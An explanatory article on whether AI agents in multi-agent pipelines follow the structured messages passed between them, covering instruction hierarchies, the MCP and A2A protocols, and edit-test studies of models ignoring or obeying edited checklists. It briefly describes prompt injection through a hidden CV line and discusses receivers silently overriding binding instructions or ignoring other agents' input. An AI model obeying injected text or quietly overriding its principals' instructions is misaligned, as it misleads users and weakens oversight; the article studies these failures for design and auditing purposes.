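# Whether AI agents follow the structured messages that other agents pass them

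## How AI agents pass work to one another

An AI agent is a language model that a developer has given a role, instructions and often tools, such as a web browser or access to a database, and that acts over one or more steps. Many AI systems join several agents into a pipeline, in which one agent does part of a job and passes its output to the next in a message. Passing this message is called a handoff. The upstream agent is the sender and the downstream agent is the receiver. Some commercial products already use such pipelines. Anthropic says that agents in coding tools such as its own Claude Code increasingly hand parts of a task to subagents, which are further copies of the model that work in parallel. A pipeline is useful only if the receiver makes proper use of what it gets, which does not always happen.

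An application builder that Anthropic described in March 2026 contains two common kinds of sender, a planner and a critic. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. It turned a one-sentence request for a retro game maker into a specification of 16 features, spread over ten rounds of work called sprints. A generator agent then writes the code. The critic, which Anthropic calls the evaluator, clicks through the running application as a user would, grades it against set criteria and returns a list of faults. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed on a contract, a list of behaviours that would count as "done". The contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria.

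Many pipelines also include a retriever, which searches a collection of documents and sends the passages that look relevant to another agent, which answers from them. A plan lists steps for the receiver to carry out and a critique lists faults for it to fix, whereas retrieved passages usually just give it information to rely on when it answers. Developers often make these structured messages, meaning messages with a fixed form, such as a numbered plan, a checklist, a scoring rubric or a record in JSON, a plain-text notation of named fields and values that ordinary programs can also read.

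### A refund record

The following case is invented. A customer asks a shop how long she has to return a pair of shoes. A policy agent looks up the shop's rules and sends this record to a writing agent, which drafts the reply:

```json
{
  "refund_window_days": 14,
  "receipt_required": true,
  "suggested_opening": "Thank you for getting in touch about your order."
}
```

The writer uses the opening line, mentions the receipt, and tells the customer that she has 30 days. Shops commonly allow 30 days, so a model trained on a lot of shop text will tend to produce that number. The customer gets a wrong answer even though the record was correct and arrived intact, and no attacker was involved. Because the writer followed two of the three fields, someone quickly checking the reply against the record might well miss the error.

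The writer had four things to work from: the message, independent evidence, a prior and standing instructions. The independent evidence was task material it could read for itself, which included the customer's email and perhaps the shop's policy page, if the developer had given it access. Its prior was what it would have written from its training alone, here "30 days". The standing instructions came from the developer and might have included a line such as "You answer customers' questions for the shop". A receiver overrides the message when it follows its prior or its independent evidence instead. In this case the writer overrode one field without a good reason.

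### Why nothing forces the message to win

The fault is very unlikely in a conventional program, because code that reads the field `refund_window_days` and prints it into a template prints 14 every time. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, estimating which token should come next given all the text so far. The 14 in the record makes "14" more likely in the reply but does not rule out "30".

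The text so far includes nearly everything the receiver has. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a model's input as the entire conversation history it receives, which may include system messages, user messages and tool outputs. The writer therefore receives the developer's instructions, the customer's email and the refund record as one long text, with markers showing where each part came from. The exception is the prior, which is stored in the numerical weights set by training and affects every word the model writes.

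*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. A programmer can send a database query in a form that guarantees the engine will never run user input as a command. A language model has no such partition between data and commands, because "there is only ever 'next token'". David C's concern is hostile text, such as a hidden line in a job applicant's CV that orders the model to approve it. Without a partition, a developer cannot reliably stop such a line from acting as a command. Nor can the developer reliably make a legitimate record act as one.

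What developers can do is train models to rank their sources. The usual scheme is an instruction hierarchy, in which text from a more trusted source prevails when instructions conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models, puts its own root rules at the top, followed by system, developer and user messages and then by default guidelines. Tool outputs come last, along with quoted text in any message, and the rulebook counts JSON as quoted text. Such content has "no authority by default": the model must treat any instruction inside it as information, unless plain text from a higher level delegates authority to it. (OpenAI revised the rulebook in August 2026; the changes it announced in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not mention this rule.)

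Under that rule, the writer doesn't have to follow instructions in the refund record, which is JSON, unless the developer tells it to in plain text. But the 14 is a fact about the shop, so a model that treats it purely as information should still give the customer the right number. The suggested opening line is closer to an instruction, so the missing delegation matters more there. Someone has to decide which fields the writer must follow and which are only advice.

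Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for the Claude models, bases a message's authority on whether the sender directs the recipient. An orchestrator, the agent that divides up a job and directs others, counts as an operator or user for its subagents, so they should treat its messages as instructions. The orchestrator should treat what the subagents send back as information, as it would documents and search results. The writer should therefore treat the refund record as an instruction if the policy agent directs the writer, but as information if the writer called on the policy agent for help.

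*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) states the same idea formally. A message *m* in a context *C* has an instruction component ψ_I(*m*, *C*), the behaviour it calls for, and a data component ψ_D(*m*, *C*), the content to process without acting on it. Both depend on *C*, so the same words can be pure data in one conversation and contain an instruction in another, and no one can tell which from the message alone.

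Both companies' documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect its document. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested how well agents follow such rankings when they read conflicting instructions from several places and can follow only one. Its 1,080 scenarios kept each instruction's wording fixed and changed only how it reached the model, and a program scored the results. In both of the open-weight Qwen model families it examined, giving an instruction the system role did not stop later instructions from overriding it. Other models may do better, but the result shows that giving an instruction a high rank does not guarantee that a model will follow it.

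### Form, truth and compliance

A handoff raises three independent questions: whether the message has valid form, whether it is true, and whether the receiver acted on it. People who check handoffs tend to conflate them.

A message's form is easy to check because a program can do it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools and data, lets a tool declare a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a result must contain and the type of each. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires a server that declares an output schema to return structured results that fit it, and recommends that the client validate them. The specification's example is a weather record that must include a number for temperature, a string for conditions and a number for humidity.

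A schema for the refund record would require a whole number, a true-or-false value and a string. It would reject "two weeks" or a record with no receipt field, but it would accept 41 in place of 14. Even if a developer added an upper limit, 41 would probably still pass. The check also runs before the writer composes the reply, so it can't catch the "30 days" there.

To check whether the claims in a message are true, the receiving agent needs evidence from outside the message. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a case in which agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on an order. A says that a named person approved refunds up to $200, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from a particular address. B has only A's word for these claims, and proof that A sent the message does not help, because A is the party in doubt. Ghosh proposes attaching to each claim records from a log that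 the sending agent cannot write to. The receiver's software checks those records and marks the claim proven, unproven or failed.

Ghosh tested this on 926 messages, 712 of which contained a falsehood. The new protocol accepted 10 of the 712. All 10 relied on stale evidence, meaning that something had really happened but a later event had undone it. Plain Agent2Agent, the main standard for messages between agents, accepted all 712, mainly because it defines no check on what a sender claims to have done.

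Cryptographic evidence for a record doesn't show whether the agent that receives it will follow it. The agent writing to the customer could receive the figure 14 in a correctly formatted message, backed by such evidence, and still tell the customer 30.

A correct reply does not show that the writer used the record, either. If the shop's real window were 30 days and the record listed 30, the writer would send the right answer whether it used the record or ignored it. Anyone who checked only the replies would conclude that the handoff worked. If the writer were ignoring the record, the fault would become visible only when the shop changed its policy.

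### What the protocols standardise

Agent2Agent, or A2A, is the standard that bears most directly on handoffs. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 froze in March 2026. As Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, sets out, it standardises four things:

- an agent card, a public file in which an agent's owner lists its skills, its network address and the login it requires;
- a task, which is one piece of delegated work, tracked by an identifier, a current state and a record of earlier exchanges;
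- a message, made of parts that may be text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data;
- an artifact, which is whatever the task produced.

MCP covers how an agent uses a tool or a resource, and A2A covers how one agent delegates work to another. A single system often uses both.

The refund record could travel by either route. Under A2A, the policy agent would send it as structured data inside a message, and the writing agent would return the finished email as an artifact. The writing agent would then report the task's state as completed, whether the email gave 14 days or 30. A2A does strictly enforce some rules about the order and type of messages. Version 1.0, for example, raises an error if an agent sends a status update before it has sent the task the update belongs to. A2A also treats the agent at the other end as opaque, which in Ghumare's account means that the caller can't see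 its tools, memory, model or internal plan. The policy agent would therefore have to work out from the email whether the writing agent had used its record.

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the writer would call the policy agent as if it were a tool and receive the record as the result. MCP has a flag for failed calls, and a tool can return an explanation with it, such as that a departure date must be in the future, so that the model can correct its request and try again. This mechanism deals with faulty requests. The components listed on MCP's site include message types, version negotiation, authorization and logging, and none of them governs what a model does with a result.

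Some pipelines pass work between agents without an agent protocol. In Anthropic's application builder, for example, one agent wrote a file and another read it. How a message is delivered makes little difference to whether the receiver follows it, because that depends on what the receiver writes after the message arrives.

### Ignoring a good message, obeying a bad one

A receiver can go wrong in two opposite ways. It can ignore a message that was right, as the writer did with the 14 days, or it can obey one that was wrong. Suppose that the shop's window is 14 days but that the policy agent sometimes garbles it and sends 41:

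| Record | Reply | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | The writer followed a good message, or happened to agree with it |
| 14 | 30 | The writer ignored a good message |
| 41 | 41 | The writer obeyed a bad message |
| 41 | 14, from the policy page | The writer overrode a bad message on independent evidence |
| 41 | 30 | The writer overrode a bad message on its prior, and was still wrong |

Agents in real pipelines sometimes ignore input from other agents and sometimes accept it without checking it. The taxonomy of multi-agent failures by Cemri and colleagues, which *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies to its own agents, includes "Ignored Other Agent's Input". *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case of the opposite failure, in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents did not check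 whether the evidence from earlier agents had any substance, and the pipeline produced a confident estimate.

Either failure can go undetected. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without a hard error. For example, the email promising 30 days would be well written, sent on time, and marked as complete.

In a pipeline, fixing one of these failures tends to make the other worse. An instruction to copy the record whatever it contains would have kept the wrong figure of "30 days" from the customer, but it would also pass on "41 days" when the record itself is wrong. Anthropic's application builder guards against both failures. Its engineers told the planner to avoid detailed technical decisions because they feared that the generator would build on any mistake in the specification. They also had the evaluator file a bug wherever the generator's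 work departed from what it and the evaluator had agreed.

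## Deciding which parts of a message the receiver must follow

The writer in the refund case got one field of three wrong, but calling it wrong assumes a standard nobody had written down. If the writer had given the customer 14 days and dropped the suggested opening line, it would still have departed from one field of three, but the shop would probably have been satisfied. Someone has to decide how the writer should treat each field before an auditor reads any replies.

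### Sorting the fields

The receiver must carry out a binding field, but it may weigh and reject an advisory one. Many fields are neither, because they state a fact, such as "14 days", that the receiver can only choose whether to rely on.

One way to classify a field is to ask what the receiver should do when it has a good reason not to follow it. If the field is binding, the receiver should comply or stop and report the problem, but never quietly do something else. If the field is advice, the receiver should do whatever works better. If the field is a claim of fact, the receiver should go by the best evidence it has, including the claim itself.

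By this test the refund record contains no binding field at all. `receipt_required` looks like one, but the requirement falls on the customer and not on the writer. Suppose, then, that the shop inspects shoes before it pays anyone back, and that the developer adds a fourth field, `"promise_refund": false`. The auditor can now write down what would count as following each field:

| Field | Kind | The reply follows it if |
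|---|---|---|
| `refund_window_days`: 14 | Claim of fact | it gives a return period for the shoes, and every period it gives for them equals 14 days |
| `receipt_required`: true | Claim of fact | it tells the customer that she needs a receipt |
| `promise_refund`: false | Binding | no sentence commits the shop to a refund |
| `suggested_opening` | Advice | it opens with that line or a close paraphrase (not doing so is no fault) |

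The wording of these conditions matters because a program that only searched the reply for "14" would pass "You have 30 days, or 14 for sale items" and fail "two weeks". The customer asked only about time, so the shop must decide whether a reply may leave out the receipt. The table counts the omission as a failure because she might otherwise arrive without one. A reply that never mentions refunds meets the condition for `promise_refund`, even if the writer ignored the field. To find out whether the record affected the reply, the auditor needs an edit test, which means changing the record and seeing whether the reply changes.

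Plans also need their binding parts separated from their advisory ones. OpenAI's prompting advice for GPT-5.5, an older model, is to state the outcome and the success criteria and let the model choose the path "unless the product requires that path". That makes the criteria binding and most of the steps advisory. A step such as backing up a database before changing it has to be binding, because an agent that skips it can still reach the stated outcome.

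Developers can also vary how easily a receiver may disregard a field. OpenAI (2025) divides its own default rules into those that only an explicit instruction can override and guidelines that context can override. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. The suggested opening is like a guideline because the writer can drop a cheerful thank-you without asking permission if the customer is writing to complain for the third time.

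### What the developers' published rules settle

OpenAI issued the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous text and found that the chain of command, which ranks the sources of instructions, was "fundamentally unchanged". In the October 2025 version, an instruction has the authority of the message that contains it, and that authority depends on the message's role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool). The developer's application, not the model, sets the role.

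None of those roles is reserved for another agent, so the authority of a handoff depends on how the developer's program inserts it. A planner's plan has a user's authority if the program pastes it as plain text into a user message, but none by default if it arrives as the result of a tool call. Developers can easily grant a user's authority by accident, since OpenAI describes the user role as partly "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Even an instruction with authority does not apply if it conflicts with a higher-level one, if a later message at the same level replaces it, or if the model identifies it as a possible mistake.

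Anthropic uses the term "principals" for the people and organisations that Claude works for, which are Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published on 21 January 2026, an orchestrator has the standing of an operator or user towards its subagents.

The two schemes can give different answers about the same field. Suppose that an agent directing the writer sends `promise_refund` in a JSON record. Under Anthropic's rule the field is an instruction, because the sender directs the recipient. Under OpenAI's it is information until someone delegates authority to it. A developer can avoid the difference by writing the delegation into the receiver's standing instructions, in plain text:

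> Obey `promise_refund`. Rely on `refund_window_days` and `receipt_required` unless the policy page contradicts them. If it does, return a conflict report instead of sending the reply. Using `suggested_opening` is optional.

Such a paragraph also gives the auditor a standard to measure against. OpenAI uses its own rulebook this way. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the rulebook "a north star" and presents tests of how well models follow it.

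### When the message is wrong, and when the receiver is

For a claim of fact, the right behaviour depends on whether the message is correct and on whether the receiver would have been correct without it. An auditor can find out the latter by running the writer with the record removed. If the shop's true window is 14 days, there are four cases:

| | Writer right on its own | Writer wrong on its own |
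|---|---|---|
| **Message right** | The record gives 14 and the writer would say 14. It should say 14. | The record gives 14 and the writer would say 30. It should follow the record. |
| **Message wrong** | The record gives 41 and the writer would say 14. It should keep to 14 and report the conflict. | The record gives 41 and the writer would say 30. It should use neither figure, and check the policy page or stop and report. |

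Unlike the auditor, the writer does not know which case applies. It sees only that the record disagrees with what it was about to write. But it can consider the evidence for its own answer. If its answer of "30 days" is based on what other shops do, it should defer to the record, because that is poor evidence about this shop. A figure from the shop's own policy page is much better evidence. A prior belief can also be good evidence when the claim is not specific to the shop. For example, if a record states that 14 days from 1 March is 20 March, the writer can correct the date without looking anything up.

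Sometimes the message and the receiver's prior contain the same error. Suppose the shop cut its window from 30 days to 14 last week, but the record still gives 30. The writer's prior is also 30, so the writer finds no conflict to report. Only a check against the policy page would catch the error.

These cases are why an auditor should not pool everything into one follow rate, the share of test messages whose content the output matches. Suppose that an auditor gives three writers 100 records each, and that every record disagrees with what the writer would have said alone. In 90 the record is right, and in 10 it is wrong and the writer would have been right. A writer that rejects a record gives its own answer instead. These are invented results:

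| Writer | Right records followed | Wrong records followed | Overall follow rate | Wrong replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 88 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 90% | 4 |
| Erratic | 80 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 20 |
| Copier | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 10 |

The careful and erratic writers have the same follow rate, but the erratic one sends five times as many wrong replies. The copier has a perfect follow rate and sends more than twice as many wrong replies as the careful writer. Easy cases hide these differences further. With another 900 records that were right and agreed with what the writers would have said anyway, the follow rates would be 99% for the careful and erratic writers and 100% for the copier.

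Measuring two rates solves most of this. The first is the share of correct messages that the receiver follows, which should be high. The second is the share of wrong messages that it follows, which should be low. Researchers measure the second rate by planting errors in messages. Both rates should cover only cases in which the message differs from the receiver's own answer.

### Reporting a conflict

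A receiver that finds a conflict does not have to choose a side. It can report the disagreement, and then either stop or ask someone. A fixed form makes such reports easy to count and hard to confuse with ordinary hedging in the reply. If the record gave 14 and the policy page gave 30, the writer could return this:

```json
{
  "status": "conflict",
  "field": "refund_window_days",
  "record_value": 14,
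  "other_value": 30,
  "other_source": "policy page",
  "reply_sent": false
}
```

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's current rules also tell the model to seek clarification when needed, to check when it expects that a person might not endorse a request on reflection, and to flag its disagreements with decisions. KIberblick's *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that the new section on human oversight asks the model to make errors and risks visible. A developer should still ask for reports explicitly. The 2025 version told the model to typically ignore instructions that do not apply, including those it suspects are mistaken. Taken alone, that rule would let a receiver drop a doubtful field without telling anyone.

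The developer also has to decide where reports go. OpenAI notes that a model used through its API cannot determine whether there is an end user. The refund case has one, but she wrote in to find out the answer, so she is the wrong person to ask. The report should go back to the policy agent for a second lookup, or to a member of staff.

Stopping costs time, so a pipeline should not demand it for every disagreement. A rough calculation shows when it pays. Let *p* be the chance that the message is wrong when it conflicts with the receiver's answer, *q* the chance that the receiver's answer is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer and *c* the cost of stopping to get the right one. Following the message then loses *pL* on average and overriding it loses *qL*. Stopping is cheaper than either when

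*c* < *L* × min(*p*, *q*).

Two conflicting answers cannot both be right, so their probabilities of being wrong, *p* and *q*, add up to at least 1, but one of them can still be very small. Suppose a wrong reply costs the shop $40 and a staff check costs $2. If the record was wrong in 30% of past conflicts with the policy page, following it loses $12 on average and overriding it loses at least $28, so the writer should ask for a check. If the record conflicts only with the writer's prior, and is wrong in 2% of such conflicts, following it loses 80 cents on average. That is less than the $2 check, so asking would waste money.

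The loss is largest when nobody can undo the action. OpenAI lists sending an email and deleting a file among the actions that may be hard or impossible to reverse and need extra care. A writer that sends its own emails should therefore stop when the policy page contradicts the record, but one that drafts for a human colleague could attach a warning to the draft. Advisory fields never need a report, but a pipeline should require one whenever the receiver cannot carry out a binding field, or could do so only by acting on something it has evidence is false.

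Auditors should count reports separately from cases where the receiver follows or overrides the message, and record how many reports were justified. Otherwise, a receiver could avoid every wrong reply by stopping every time.

### Strict obedience or independent judgement

Some developers will want a receiver to do exactly what the message specifies, mainly because that makes it predictable. OpenAI defends writing out default rules for a similar reason, arguing that a model would be less predictable for people if it worked everything out from general principles. If an executor follows its plan to the letter, a person can read the plan beforehand, change a line and know what will change in the result, but that edit may do nothing if the executor treats the plan as a suggestion. Strict obedience also makes faults easier to trace, because a wrong result from an executor that follows the plan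 exactly must come from the plan.

Plans contain mistakes, and a person who could correct them may never read the plan. Plans also leave out details, so a receiver can't rely on the written instructions alone. OpenAI expects models in agentic work to fill in missing details autonomously while controlling their effects on the world. According to the new Model Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a purely literal model fails "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate".

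Those who favour independent judgement add that the receiver often has evidence the sender lacked. The policy agent looked up a rule, but the writer has read the customer's email and may have learned that she bought the shoes in a sale with different terms. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to find the best action in situations that rules don't anticipate, and its constitution mostly sets out considerations to weigh rather than fixed rules.

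But receivers also make mistakes, such as the original "30 days". Published guidance may not help much with difficult cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's rulebook have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model how to make hard decisions. A receiver that privately overrides a message also takes control away from whoever wrote or approved it. OpenAI warns of a model "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse".

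Developers can resolve much of this dispute by deciding field by field what the receiver must follow. The objection to obedience is strongest when the receiver has no way to report an error, and the objection to judgement when it overrides the message silently. Making a field binding and requiring the receiver to report conflicts meets both objections, though it adds some delay. For a field that contains a claim, developers still need to find out how often the sender and the receiver are each wrong when they disagree in that pipeline. If the policy lookup is nearly always right and the writer is guessing from what other shops do, the writer should defer to the lookup.

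## Testing a handoff by editing the message

A developer who wants the writer to defer to the policy lookup still has to check whether it does. Finding that the replies agree with the records is weak evidence, because a writer can ignore a record and still match it. This is especially likely when both agents have read the customer's email and the shop's policy page, or when they run on the same model and so share a prior.

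Showing that an agent received a message doesn't prove that it followed the message either. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested customer-service agents on a complaint about a service outage. The company's policy was to offer a 30-day extension and then, if the customer declined it, a single 50% service credit. The multi-agent system retrieved this policy in all 30 of its trials, but the credit step appears in the logs of only 14.

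An auditor can confuse two properties of communication between artificial agents. Positive signalling means that the message depends on the sender's state, and positive listening means that the receiver's behaviour depends on the message. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, take these terms from Lowe and colleagues (2019). Lowe and colleagues showed that widely used measures can detect signalling in systems with no listening, so measuring listening requires an edit test.

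### How the edit test works

The test has five steps:

1. Choose a field and write down what would count as following it.
2. Change the field to a value for which exactly one output is correct. That output should differ both from the original one and from what the receiver would produce on its own.
3. Keep everything else the same, including the instructions, the customer's email, the model and its settings.
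4. Run the receiver again from the moment the message arrives.
5. Compare the new output with the one that the edited message implies.

Most mistakes happen in the second step. Suppose the auditor changes `refund_window_days` from 14 to 30. A writer that never reads the record will say 30 anyway and pass every time. If the auditor changes it to 400 instead, a careful writer might reject it as a typo. Values such as 21 or 45 are believable, and a writer is unlikely to produce them without reading the record.

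Some fields don't determine a single output. Changing `promise_refund` from false to true lifts a ban on promising refunds, but a good reply might still not promise one. The auditor can therefore run many cases under each value and compare how often the replies promise a refund. If the two rates are the same, the field has no effect.

An edit also has to leave the rest of the message consistent. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes a program that edits evidence to produce training cases for a model that checks rule-governed decisions. The program discards any edit that disturbs a condition other than the target. It then computes the new decision from the rule rather than having a model predict it, since the prediction might conflict with the rule. If the refund record also listed a last return date and an auditor changed only the 14, the record would contradict itself, and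 the writer could reasonably go by the date.

The fourth step, rerunning everything after the edit, matters most in long chains. *Project Ariadne* (2026) edits one step of an agent's reasoning, then reruns the agent from that point and samples the later steps afresh. An auditor should do the same with a pipeline. Restarting the whole pipeline would make the policy agent write a new record, which would overwrite the edit, and reusing the old later steps would prevent the edit from having any effect. Fresh sampling adds random variation, so the auditor also needs reruns without the edit for comparison.

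Deleting the message to see whether the results get worse can be misleading. Zhang and Emu gave Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, messages from another agent while it worked on competition mathematics problems. The messages raised its accuracy by 15 points, but messages of similar length that the sender had written for different problems still raised it by 8.3 points. More than half of the gain therefore didn't depend on the message being about the problem Qwen3-4B was solving. The agents exchanged internal numerical states instead of text, so the proportions may be different for written messages. An edit test avoids this difficulty because both runs include a message.

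### Twelve models and their own checklists

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) ran the edit test on 12 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. Each model read a task, wrote a structure such as a filled-in checklist, and then gave a decision. The researchers chose tasks in which a fixed rule determines the decision from the structure, so every edit implies one new answer.

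One task was to grade a student's explanation of why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. Qwen 3 8B marked seven of the eight checklist items as true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed one of the seven to false without changing the student's answer. The model gave a grade of 6, as the edited checklist implies.

To turn many such cases into a score, let *m* be the structure a model wrote, *y* its decision and *C* the rule. After the researchers replace *m* with an edited structure *m′*, the model gives a new decision *y′*. Over *N* cases, the two measures are:

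F_ID = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[*y* = *C*(*m*)]

F_Strong = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[*y* = *C*(*m*) and *y′* = *C*(*m′*)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. F_ID is the share of cases in which the decision fits the structure before the edit. F_Strong is the share in which it fits both before and after. The difference between them is the share in which the decision fits before the edit but not after.

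| Task and dataset | Structure the model writes | Edit | Average gap over 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers (RiceChem) | Checklist of 6 to 8 true-or-false items | Flip items | 18 points |
| Fact-checking claims (AVeriTeC) | Yes-or-no answers to 1 to 7 sub-questions | Flip answers | 24 points |
| Predicting what a Python function returns (CRUXEval) | Line-by-line trace of the variables | Change a value | 24 points |
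| Checking statements against a table (TabFact) | Query in a small formal language | Swap columns or operators | 7 points |

Without the largest model, the gaps in the first three rows range from 18 to 23 points. In chemistry grading, the average model was consistent in 63% of cases before the edit and in 46% both before and after it. In fact-checking, the figures were 70% and 46%. The gap understates the failure rate because it is a share of all cases, including those that were already inconsistent before the edit. Among cases that were consistent before the edit, about 28% in grading and about 35% in fact-checking failed after it.

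The gap for table queries is small only because most models' decisions seldom matched their own queries to begin with. The match rate was 4% for Gemma 2 2B and 11% for Qwen 3 1.7B, so it had little room to fall.

The fact-checking figure is the least reliable of the four. The dataset has only 178 claims, while grading and table queries each have more than 1,200 cases. The paper also contains a second set of results for eight of the models. Their average fact-checking gap is 48 points in that set but about 20 points in the 12-model results, so a fact-checking gap quoted from this paper is ambiguous unless its set is given.

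Disregarding their fact-checking checklists may also have made the models more accurate. Accuracy averaged 82% without a checklist, which the researchers measured for 11 of the 12 models, and 61% with one. A model that kept its first verdict would have failed the edit test, but it may often have been right about the claim.

### Which edits the models followed

Somov and colleagues corrected the wrong structures a model had written and put errors into the correct ones. In chemistry grading, the models followed the corruptions more often than the corrections. The two rates were closer to equal in fact-checking, and results were mixed for the table queries. The Falcon models followed corruptions more readily across all three datasets.

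If receivers in general behave this way, a pipeline would spread its senders' mistakes more reliably than corrections to those mistakes. But the comparison is imperfect because each model received corrections only on tasks where its structure was wrong, and corruptions only where its structure was right. The corrected tasks were probably harder for it, which could make any edit harder to act on. Some corrections also changed several items at once.

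Evidence from separate agents suggests the opposite. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-4B answer questions independently, then read another copy's full reasoning and revise their answers if they chose. On medical questions, a correct message led a copy to correct a wrong answer in 80% of cases, and a wrong message led it to change a right answer to a wrong one in 58%. Correct messages also had the larger effect on the other three benchmarks, though the difference was small on school mathematics. One plausible reason is that these messages contained arguments, and a sound argument can persuade a model in a way that a changed tick in a checklist can't.

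Larger models did not always follow edits better. On the code traces, Falcon 3 3B gave the return value implied by the edited trace in 41% of cases. The largest Qwen model did so in only 16%, although its answers had matched its own unedited traces about three-quarters of the time. The 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models also scored well below much smaller Llama and Falcon models.

The test probably went wrong because the model could still see the function. For example, a function might add 1 to its input, store the result as `y` and return twice `y`. For an input of 3, the trace lists `y` as 4 and the answer is 8. If the researchers change `y` to 7 in the trace, the trace implies an answer of 14, but a model that is good at reading code can still work out 8 from the function without using the trace. Somov and colleagues concluded that the larger Qwen models were doing this.

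The 8 is also the right answer to the original question. The edit test counts it as a failure because the test measures whether the structure influenced the output. Whether it should have depends on what the developer wanted the receiver to do with that field. Ignoring a trace that a person has corrected by hand is a fault, but if the trace contains an accidental error, most developers would want the receiver to recompute the answer from the code.

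### Handing the last step to a tool

A receiver can fail the edit test because it ignored the message, or because it tried to use the message and made a mistake. Mistakes were easy to make in the standard set-up because the models had to write the final answer directly after the edited structure, without writing out any steps. Counting eight ticks that way is hard for a small model, and executing a query over a table is harder.

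Somov and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a tool that applies the rule. The model passed its structure to the tool instead of giving a decision itself, and the tool's result counted as the decision. After an edit, the researchers only had to check whether the model passed on the edited structure.

For most combinations of model and dataset, the gap fell below 3 points. The main exceptions were small models on chemistry grading, where the gap was still 26 points for Gemma 2 2B and 18 for Falcon 3 3B. Writing the checklist as a valid tool call may have been too hard for them. The size of the improvement in fact-checking is uncertain because the reported starting gaps differ. They are 63 points for Qwen 3 8B and 62 for Qwen 3 1.7B in the tool comparison, but 41 and 17 in the 12-model results. Either way, the remaining gap with the tool was at most 3 points.

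The researchers take this to show that much of the original gap came from difficulty in applying the rule. That explanation is convincing for the chemistry and table tasks, but less so for the other two. A fact-checking checklist has at most seven yes-or-no answers, which isn't much to combine, and the researchers suggest that the models were reluctant to revise a verdict they had already chosen. They also attribute the Qwen models' code results to the models bypassing the trace. The tool removes both the calculation and the model's chance to prefer its own answer, since the model can only copy out a structure, so one would expect a gap near zero under either explanation.

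Two other controls better distinguish the causes of failure. An auditor can show the receiver the edited structure without the original task. If the receiver then gives the answer the structure implies, it can apply the rule, and its failures when it also sees the task are overrides. The auditor can also keep the message the same and let the receiver reason at greater length.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tried the second of these controls with two agents running on Qwen3.5-27B. One agent held a manual of 1,024 yes-or-no service decisions and sent all of it in a compact code. The other agent, the reader, had to look up a single entry. The reader answered 22 of 25 cases correctly with up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, and all 25 when the limit was raised to 32,768 with an identical prompt. An auditor who stopped at the first result might have concluded that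 the reader was ignoring the message, when it needed more tokens to reason.

With the tool, average accuracy in Somov and colleagues' experiment fell from 49% to 28% on table queries, from 40% to 30% on code and from 59% to 50% in fact-checking, and stayed about the same in chemistry grading. Badly formed tool calls may explain part of the drop. A tool also computes exactly what it receives, so any error in the structure carries into the answer and the model cannot override it.

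The refund writer needs no such tool because it only has to repeat the 14. A simple factual field like this is a good place to begin an audit, since arithmetic can't be the reason for a wrong number in the reply.

### Separate agents and newer models

In *Breaking the Chain*, models read their own structures after someone else had edited them. The edited text appeared at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had just written it. A receiver in a pipeline gets its message from outside, perhaps as a user message or a tool result, and might trust it more or less than its own text. The researchers switched off Qwen 3's reasoning mode, which probably made calculation errors more common. They tested no closed models, and all the models they tested are older than those most developers use in December 2026.

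The standard prompt also didn't mention that anyone might have altered the structure. A model that noticed a clash between the edited checklist and the student's answer could reasonably have treated the checklist as mistaken. (Telling the models to put the structure first had uneven effects, while training them on examples of following it usually helped more.)

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an edit test between separate agents. One agent drafted an answer with its reasoning, and a second agent, the receiver, read the draft alongside its own evidence and gave a final answer. The researchers reversed the draft's conclusion but kept its cited evidence and step-by-step form. In all 11 combinations of receiver and question-answering benchmark they tested, replacing a correct conclusion with a wrong one lowered the receiver's accuracy,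 and replacing a wrong conclusion with the correct one raised it.

Smaller edits had less reliable effects. When Gong and colleagues changed only the final answer line and one sentence stating the conclusion, the effect was statistically significant in four of nine combinations. The rest of the draft still supported the old answer, so the receiver got a contradictory message. An auditor who edits one line of a long report would probably have the same problem. A record with independent fields is easier to edit without creating a contradiction.

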